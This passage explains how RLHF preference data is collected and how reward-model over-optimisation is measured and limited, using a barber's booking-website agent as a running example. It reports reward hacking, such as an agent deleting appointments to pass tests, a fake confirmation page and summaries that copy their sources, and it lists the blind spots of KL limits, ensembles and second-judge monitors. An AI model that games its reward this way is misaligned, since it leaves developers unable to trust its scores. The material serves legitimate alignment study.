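When policies were trained on 60,000 labels, judges preferred the online policy to one trained on comparisons of the original model's outputs by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels, online collection made no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, because language models can already recognise sentiment from a few examples. The summarisation results are uncertain, because the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be nearly as large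 as the online advantage.

### How often to refit

Running the loop continuously was difficult. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They checked labellers with questions whose answers were known, but those questions used outputs from the original model. As the policy's style changed, labellers could distinguish the test questions from the real ones.

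Ziegler and colleagues also describe an overnight training run in which a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, but the policy learned to produce sexually explicit passages, which labellers had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop training.

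They recommended working in batches. Developers would collect comparisons, fit the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect the next batch from the new policy. This gives developers time to check the labels and inspect each component separately.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected comparisons in roughly weekly batches. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. The researchers then updated the reward models and policies and put the new policies into the same interface. The data came first from the initial models, then from replies that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and finally from the weekly policies.

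The later conversations scored higher on the researchers' own reward models and added high-quality examples that the early data lacked. A reward model needs such examples to distinguish a good reply from an excellent one. Crowdworkers also preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained on the fixed dataset. Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data to separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data.

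### Which pairs to ask about

The simplest choice is to compare outputs sampled from the current policy. These reflect the agent's current behaviour, but many of them are similar and hard to choose between. When two labellers each chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even the researchers agreed with each other only 61% of the time.

A developer can instead look for informative pairs. If the reward model predicts a 50% chance that A wins, the answer provides one bit of information under the Bradley–Terry model. At 90%, it provides 0.47 bits on average. Ziegler and colleagues point to established methods for choosing whole batches of informative examples, including picking those with uncertain predictions, those that would change the model most, or those unlike the ones already labelled. But a prediction near 50% can mean either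 that the reward model hasn't learned to compare the two websites or that they are equally good. Answers about equally good websites are mostly noise, which may be one reason Christiano and colleagues' similar method had mixed results.

It is also useful to compare the agent's old and new behaviour. In some queries, Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy. They used the answers to measure whether training was working, and then as training data. If the barber's agent began to build worse websites than the original model, such queries would reveal it even while the predicted reward was rising.

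### Who judges

New comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about what judges prefer, but not the judges' own mistakes. In the summarisation experiments, the online policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They may also have checked for copying as a fast way to confirm accuracy. Each new round of labels then reinforced the copying.

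The developer of the barber's agent could face the same problem if judges reward pages that resemble a familiar template. Having several people answer some of the same questions, as Ziegler and colleagues did for 5% of their queries, helps find inconsistent judges. This overlap does not reveal a shortcut that all the judges share, so someone who understands the task also has to inspect the winning outputs.

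Judges' standards can change during training too. In an earlier version of the project, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the policy's changing outputs. A language model can judge many more pairs than people can and answers immediately, but training then moves the policy towards that model's preferences, including its biases.

### Fresh outputs without fresh judgements

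DPO made it possible to skip the loop and train directly on stored pairs, which started a dispute about whether online training was necessary. Most experiments on this question use "online" in a narrower sense. The policy generates new outputs during training, but a reward model fitted to the original comparisons scores them, so people provide no new judgements.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that this helped. The reason is not obvious, since the reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the stored pairs. The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter model as the source of true preferences to label four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. They then trained online and offline policies on these labels with the same loss, a relative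 of DPO. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies were generally better, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets.

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied outputs | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle it and train offline | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
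| The stored outputs are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Reward models classify pairs better than offline policies do | Compare each policy's accuracy with the quality of its outputs | Reward models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its quality |
| The DPO-style loss causes the problem | Train only on the preferred output in each pair | The gap mostly remained |
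| The policies are too small | Increase them from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The first test shows that the order of the training data matters. Offline training on the saved data in its original order repeats the online run exactly. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, but shuffling it thoroughly did. A policy therefore seems to benefit most from comparisons between outputs it might currently write, though the comparisons can be somewhat out of date. This supports collecting labels in batches, as long as the policy does not change too much between them.

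The offline policies learned to recognise the preferred output in stored pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy. The online policies did no better than chance at this but wrote better outputs. Having the starting model write at least one output in each pair improved offline datasets the most. Large quality differences between the two outputs did not help if both came from much later policies.

Fresh human judgements are still necessary despite these results. The reward model's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, and the policy's true quality eventually fell too. Sampling new outputs makes better use of the existing comparisons, but having people judge those outputs adds information about behaviour the comparisons didn't cover.

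### What the stored data has to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical explanation of the gap. It rests on two conditions, both of which limit how much more likely a new policy can make any reply than the starting model did:

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ C

A starting model covers a policy if the policy is never more than C times as likely as the starting model to give any reply. Global coverage requires this for every policy, so the starting model must give every possible reply at least a 1/C chance. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas local coverage is enough for online methods with a bounded reward.

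DPO can fail by shifting probability to outputs that nobody has judged. Suppose the starting model builds page A half the time and page B half the time, and never builds page C, which nobody has judged. The barber likes A and B equally, so the best policy keeps their probabilities the same. DPO might instead reduce each to 45.2%. With β = 0.1, A and B each have an implied score of 0.1 × log(0.452/0.5), or about −0.01. Their scores are still equal, so the loss on any comparison of A and B is the same as for the best policy. But the model now builds page C 9.6% of the time.

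An online method samples from the policy, so it will eventually produce page C, and the KL penalty will then count against that page. If rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, which is 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. This bound alone does not keep every reply's probability close to its original value, so the theorem still requires local coverage.

Song and colleagues use this result to design a hybrid algorithm, HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh outputs:

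HyPO loss = DPO loss + λ × KL divergence from the starting model

HyPO's fresh outputs need no labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than full online reinforcement learning, so better control of the KL divergence explains only part of the gap between DPO and online reinforcement learning.

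### Learning to judge before learning to write

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that the rest of the explanation lies in the relative difficulty of learning a reward model and a policy from comparisons. The paper first proves that online and offline methods arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules and training finds the best solution in each case. Any advantage of online training must therefore come from real training departing from these assumptions.

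The proposed explanation is that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognising a good summary from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well under such rules. DPO has to search among all the policies the network can represent, which takes more data.

In the main experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 25 summaries of each Reddit post, and a reward model chose the best and worst for another round of DPO, with no new human labels. Judged by GPT-4o, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time after ordinary DPO, 52.2% after a second pass through the same pairs, and 59.3% after the round with new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that the rule for judging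 summaries is simpler than the rule for writing them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* then uses two tests to remove the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In the first, summaries had only two words, so writing one was hardly harder than judging one. The advantage of online training shrank to 23.2%, against 21.9% for offline training. The second test rewarded summaries for how much wording they shared with a hidden reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

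Both results fit the explanation, but changing the task may also have changed other things. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models handle paraphrases better, which is a different reason the reward model might be worth having. The assumption that judging is easier also fails for some agent work, as with the subtle security flaws mentioned earlier.

### Why one round can improve the next

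The experiments so far kept the human judgements fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a loop in which the label for every new pair follows the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. In each round, the current policy writes a batch of pairs, and DPO fits the next policy to them.

Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the target, which is the best policy under the KL penalty. The further away the policy is, the less its outputs reveal about the target. Kim and colleagues measure this with a coverage number that is 1 at the target and at most exp(2r) at distance r. With high probability, the distance after the next round satisfies

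(new distance)² ≤ k × coverage / (batch size)

where k collects the remaining factors, including the number of features and a logarithmic term. Suppose the policy starts at distance 3, coverage is as poor as the bound allows, and the batch is large enough to make k/(batch size) equal to 0.01.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage number | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
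| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

Each round brings the policy closer, which makes the next batch more informative. If a developer collected all five batches from the starting policy, the coverage number would stay at 403 and the same formula would give a final distance of 0.90. But with batches one-fifth as large, the first round's bound would be 4.5, which is larger than the starting distance, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. Refitting very often on tiny batches therefore does not make up for having too little data.

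Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, offline learning can need C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to reach a distance ε, where C is the coverage number at the start. On-policy learning needs the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R is an upper bound on the starting distance. With C = 20,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 200 million comparisons for offline learning and one million for on-policy learning.

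The proof also suggests that batches should be large early in the loop, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. It also suggests that each round should measure its KL penalty from the original model rather than the previous round's policy. Otherwise the changes accumulate, and ten rounds with β = 0.1 amount to a single round with β = 0.01. The next section covers how strict the penalty should be.

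Kim and colleagues also propose a way to choose pairs that needs only two rounds. Half the pairs in each batch come from the current policy, and half come from a fixed set that the developer designs before training to limit the greatest uncertainty about any reply. The method requires a known list of features on which preferences depend linearly, and a calculation for every prompt. There is no such list for what the barber considers a trustworthy page, but a developer could approximate the method by adding deliberately varied pages to the agent's own attempts.

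### When stored comparisons work better

Fresh outputs are less useful when the policy cannot yet produce anything worth comparing. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with two rounds of DPO each. In each round, the pairs came either from a stored dataset of other models' replies or from the policy itself, and the same automated judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

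| Data in rounds 1 and 2 | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, benefited more from fresh data every time. Zephyr did best with stored data first and fresh data second. Phi-2 changed little, and fresh data in the first round made it slightly worse.

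Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy needs diverse examples to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it needs high-quality examples, and its own outputs are now good enough to provide them. To tell which stage a policy is in, they test whether the stored replies or the policy's own outputs are closer to what the judge prefers.

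This is compatible with the coverage theorem, which guarantees fast progress only if each batch is large enough given the starting policy's coverage. A weak policy needs a larger batch because most of its pairs compare one poor reply with another. Zephyr's first batch may have been too small, though Sun and colleagues did not measure the theorem's coverage number. The stored replies gave the policy a better starting point.

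The results also fit those of Tang and colleagues, who first trained their starting policy to imitate the replies in the stored dataset. Their policies could already write such replies, so they had less to gain from stored examples than Zephyr did. For the barber's agent, it would make sense to begin with demonstrations and stored comparisons of good websites, then switch to comparisons of the agent's own websites once some of them are worth choosing.

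### From single replies to long jobs

Ziegler and colleagues could collect 60,000 labels because each summary was at most 75 tokens long. If a programmer needs an hour to compare two records of a 40-step job, 60,000 comparisons would take about 30 years of full-time work. A developer therefore has to collect far fewer comparisons and choose them more carefully.

The developer can save the judge effort by copying the project at an important step, such as choosing a database, and letting the agent continue from there in two ways. The judge then compares the two choices without having to read two unrelated jobs. Old comparisons remain useful when the developer refits the reward model, as long as new ones cover what the agent has started to do differently.

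Because new attempts can do real damage, the agent should practise on a copy of the barber's system, with invented customers and no ability to send real messages. The comparisons will then reflect how the copy behaves, so the developer still needs a small, supervised trial on the real system. Judges need a way to stop training even more here than they did on the night of the sign error.

The theory applies only partly to agents. Song and colleagues treat a whole reply as one action, which is reasonable because each new token only extends the text. An agent also receives test results, error messages and remarks from the barber, which it can't fully predict. Small changes at each step also compound over a long job, as an earlier section showed, so even local coverage can be poor.

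However, long tasks provide a reason to collect fresh data that single replies lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that learning through interaction is usually justified by learners' need to practise recovering from their own mistakes, which a language model has little opportunity to do because it can't delete tokens. But a coding agent can rewrite a file or replace a database, and only its own attempts show which mistakes it makes and whether it recovers from them. The paper predicts that online training has a larger advantage on tasks with many steps, but doesn't test this.

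### Correcting a hand-written reward

Where a developer can write down most of what counts as success, people's judgements can go towards fixing what the written reward gets wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this preference-based reward repair. The reward for each step becomes

r = hand-written reward + g

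where g is a learned correction that starts at zero. In every round, the agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an older version of the agent. Exploits tend to stand out beside the reference policy's ordinary behaviour.

Suppose the hand-written reward gives the barber's agent 10 points for passing the booking tests and subtracts 0.1 per step. In one attempt, the agent deletes the old appointments and passes in 10 steps, scoring 9. The older agent moves the appointments safely and passes in 30 steps, scoring 7. The barber prefers the second attempt, although the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice only a 12% chance. A correction of −5 for deleting appointments lowers the first score to 4 and raises the predicted chance to 95%. Adding 5 points for moving appointments would fit the choice equally well, but could teach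 the agent to move them unnecessarily.

The method favours the first kind of correction by adding two penalties to the usual preference loss. One penalty keeps g close to zero for both attempts when the hand-written reward ranks a pair correctly. The other keeps g close to zero for the preferred attempt when the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, so most of the correction lowers the score of the rejected attempt. Both penalties weaken over time, in case the hand-written reward was wrong in some other way.

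Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested reward repair in four simulations whose rewards had known flaws. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed blocked a motorway entrance. In another, a system for giving insulin saved money but harmed the patient's health. After two updates, reward repair beat every other method in three simulations and matched the best one in the traffic simulation. With the full number of comparisons, it matched or beat all of them, including methods that learned the whole reward from preferences. It also beat the reference policy every time.

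Replacing the method's new loss with the ordinary preference loss made results worse and less stable. Even with the new loss, two other ways of correcting the hand-written reward needed more comparisons than the full method, except in the traffic simulation. In the insulin simulation, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

A program made all the choices in these experiments, using the true reward and some random error, so the results don't show how well people would notice each exploit. The method also needs a hand-written reward that is mostly right. For the barber's website, this reward could cover bookings, speed and the safety of the appointment list, with comparisons to correct its loopholes. A reward for the look of the page would still have to be learned from people's choices.

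## Deciding how far to optimise against the reward model

Even with fresh comparisons in every round, a developer has to decide how hard to train the policy against the current reward model. Too little training misses possible improvements, while too much leads the policy to exploit the reward model's errors, as in the earlier table of booking pages. Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher score still means better work. That point depends on how far the policy has moved and how much preference data the reward model was trained on.

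### A curve that rises and then falls

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They treated its score as the gold reward, the trusted measure of quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

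They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. The curves are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (α − β log d)

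α determines how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of replies.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 replies. With 22,000 replies, d is 3 and the gold reward falls to 0.75. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 0.9 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, compared with 4 for best-of-n. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method is a poor guide for the other.

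Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models resisted over-optimisation better, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that stronger policies do not exploit a reward model sooner. But Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

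### What a KL penalty changes

The usual protection against over-optimisation is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied it, all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on the curve, much as stopping sooner would have. It also raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

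One reason a penalty may fail to improve the trade-off is that KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the change is good. In the booking example, raising the share of faulty pages from 0.1% to 12.9% takes a KL divergence of only 0.5. A limit of 5, set to allow useful improvements, would easily allow this harmful change too.

Methods that train on pairs directly have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. With weak penalties, the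 policies often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and IPO was less prone to it than the other two methods. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted the win rate, so a developer could not have found the peak by watching either. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the stored pairs not determining the probability of unseen replies, the same gap as with page C in the previous section.

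### How much improvement the data can support

These curves show that a limit exists, but not how it depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for this in September 2026. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget K, and the average gain over the starting policy is at most

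σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

The two quantities inside the square root come from separate halves of the proof.

The first half concerns the KL budget. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice follows the normal distribution, in which very high values are extremely rare. A policy that reliably finds them must make rare choices common, and that requires KL divergence. A standard inequality turns this into a limit that holds for every positive number t:

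gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The first term comes from the KL budget, and the second accounts for the spread of rewards. Minimising the sum over t gives σ√(2K).

The second half counts responses instead of using the KL budget. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is average and choosing it brings no gain. Of the responses that appear, about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The argument also holds when the labels contain errors, since errors only remove information.

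The next table applies the law with p = 0.01. The third column gives the KL budget beyond which the number of comparisons becomes the tighter limit, and the last column gives the n at which best-of-n sampling uses this budget.

| Comparisons | Largest gain, in standard deviations | Useful KL budget | Replies in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 545 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 5,400 |
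| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 54,000 |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 multiplies the labelling cost by a hundred and raises the cap by about 37%. The law also implies that developers should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by 2.3 for each tenfold increase. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

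Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order as the upper bound. For large budgets and datasets, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of that bound.

### Testing the law

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The researchers took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots about code, mathematics and other topics, and generated 600 responses to each. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of these responses. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they tried best-of-n with many values of n and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

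With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit was similar for the larger proxies and for an idealised form of KL-penalised training, and only slightly weaker when label noise reversed about a third of the choices. However, log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

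The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, as in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. The proxies in the experiment generalised, since they improved results on prompts that no comparison covered. The theory accounts for this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. Nobody can measure p directly, and an estimate of p ten times too high makes the recommended KL budget too large by about 2.3.

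The first half of the proof relies on weaker assumptions. It requires the starting policy's rewards to have thin tails, like those of a normal distribution, but does not require responses to be independent of one another. The researchers examined the gold rewards on four prompts and found that they were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of poor responses than of good ones.

The gold reward was again a model, and the researchers selected from existing responses without training a policy. They also used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer without a trusted score cannot do.

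### Pairs chosen during training, and longer jobs

The proof assumes that the developer picks all the pairs in advance, without information about rewards or the upcoming prompt. In online learning, each batch depends on earlier answers and on the policy's current behaviour. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work, but we can infer some of what would change from their argument.

If rewards are independent, choosing pairs cleverly cannot raise the cap, because earlier answers contain no information about a response that nobody has compared, but it can bring the result closer to the cap. The method behind the guaranteed gain compares every pair in a fixed set, so 10,000 comparisons cover only 141 responses. A knockout tournament, where each match depends on earlier results, could find the best of 10,001 responses with the same number of comparisons if the judges make no mistakes.

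Collecting comparisons on the task at hand helps more than collecting general ones. If every response in the data is relevant, p is 1, and 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of 4.5 standard deviations, the same as 1,000,000 general comparisons with p = 0.01. For the barber's agent, a modest number of comparisons between booking pages could therefore help more than a much larger set of chat ratings.

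The law does not capture how, when rewards are related, one good page also helps the policy find a better one. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model during training. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of β d log k. In the reinforcement-learning example above, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 0.9 to 2.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption, and the formula must fail once the rounds become very short.

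Long jobs make a KL budget harder to set because the divergence adds up over steps. A total of 5.3 spread over 40 steps leaves 0.13 per step, but important decisions need much more. Raising the chance that the agent picks the right database from 10% to 90% takes 1.8, so the whole budget allows about three such changes. If a developer instead sets a fixed budget per step, longer jobs get a larger total, even though there are no more comparisons to support it.

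The independence assumption is especially poor here because thousands of possible jobs share the same choice of database, so the law may be too pessimistic. But the law limits only the average gain and doesn't rule out an occasional disaster. For example, an agent could improve the average booking page by three standard deviations and still delete one shop's appointment list.

### Reward models that check one another

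Developers cannot determine exactly where to stop from the curves or the law, so other safeguards are meant either to detect when training begins to do harm or to make the reward harder to exploit.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget | Limits how far the policy moves | A harmful change that needs little movement |
| Ensemble | Combines several reward models | An error they all share |
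| Pessimistic score | Marks down unfamiliar outputs | A faulty output that looks familiar |
| Second judge | Ends training when an independent score falls | An error both judges share, or a rare one |

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores. The first takes the average, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

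score = average − λ × variance

Suppose three reward models give the faulty booking page scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and a sound page 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The faulty page has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.57. The sound page has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0.2, and it also scores higher under the third rule with λ = 2, 0.56 to 0.45. With λ = 0.5, the faulty page would still score higher under the third rule.

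Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but averaging did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the policy clearly worse.

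Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

score = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) )

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the average is over the rewards r that are possible under the uncertain reward model. The formula gives the ordinary average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. Approximating it up to the variance term gives the third rule.

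No rule for combining scores helps if all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data. In best-of-n summarising, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning, and to 90% when the members were also pretrained separately. Separate pretraining makes the models' errors more varied but takes a lot of compute.

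After reinforcement learning, however, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. These habits appeared whether the reward came from the ensemble or from one of its members. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training data, but reinforcement learning can move a policy toward unfamiliar outputs that every member misjudges in the same way.

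Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on this. If J judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even 100 judges would be worth only 1.8.

Disagreement between the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives a page 0.9, the page may deserve that score, or it may deserve 0.4 and every judge may have overrated it. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. If a test booking made through the barber's page never reached the shop, for example, that would show the judges had overrated the page. In a small experiment on school mathematics, five judges together chose slightly better answers than single judges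 did on average, but no cautious or weighted rule for combining their scores clearly beat the plain average. This is weak evidence about the rules, because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

### Lower scores for unfamiliar outputs

Ensembles infer uncertainty from disagreement, whereas Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure directly how unfamiliar a response is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. They trained the network on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used the adjusted score to choose among up to 512 responses.

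The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best sample size and, after the arrow, with 512 responses.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus unfamiliarity | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

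The adjustment removed most of the decline on familiar problems, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, and ignoring the reward model worked better. A pessimistic score can reduce the influence of a bad reward model, but it cannot make that model more accurate.

Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they treat all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to overrate them. Their method still penalises an original page that the barber would love. It may also fail to penalise the fake "Booking confirmed" page, since it looks exactly like a normal one.

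### Stopping on a second judge

The most direct way to find the peak is to score saved versions of the policy with a judge not used in training. Yang and colleagues did this with their gold judge in the rubric experiments. In *ViCo*, a system for writing code that reproduces charts, the training reward and a separate GPT-4o score rose together, but the GPT-4o score levelled off after 1,500 steps, slipping from 3.6 to 3.5. *ViCo* (2026) recommends stopping between 1,000 and 1,500 steps.

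A stopping rule can also respond to signs that the policy is exploiting the reward model. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than those produced by ordinary training or training with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) instead monitors scores on separate evaluation tasks. In a simulation of healthy and over-optimised runs, 98% of its alarms were correct and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs. A rule that stopped every run at a fixed point raised far too many false alarms, and one that waited for the training loss to level off missed half the failures. Nobody has yet shown that EvalStop does as well on real training runs.

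The second judge needs to make different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a general language model not trained on that data. The general model detected more over-optimisation, because the larger reward model shared some of the errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

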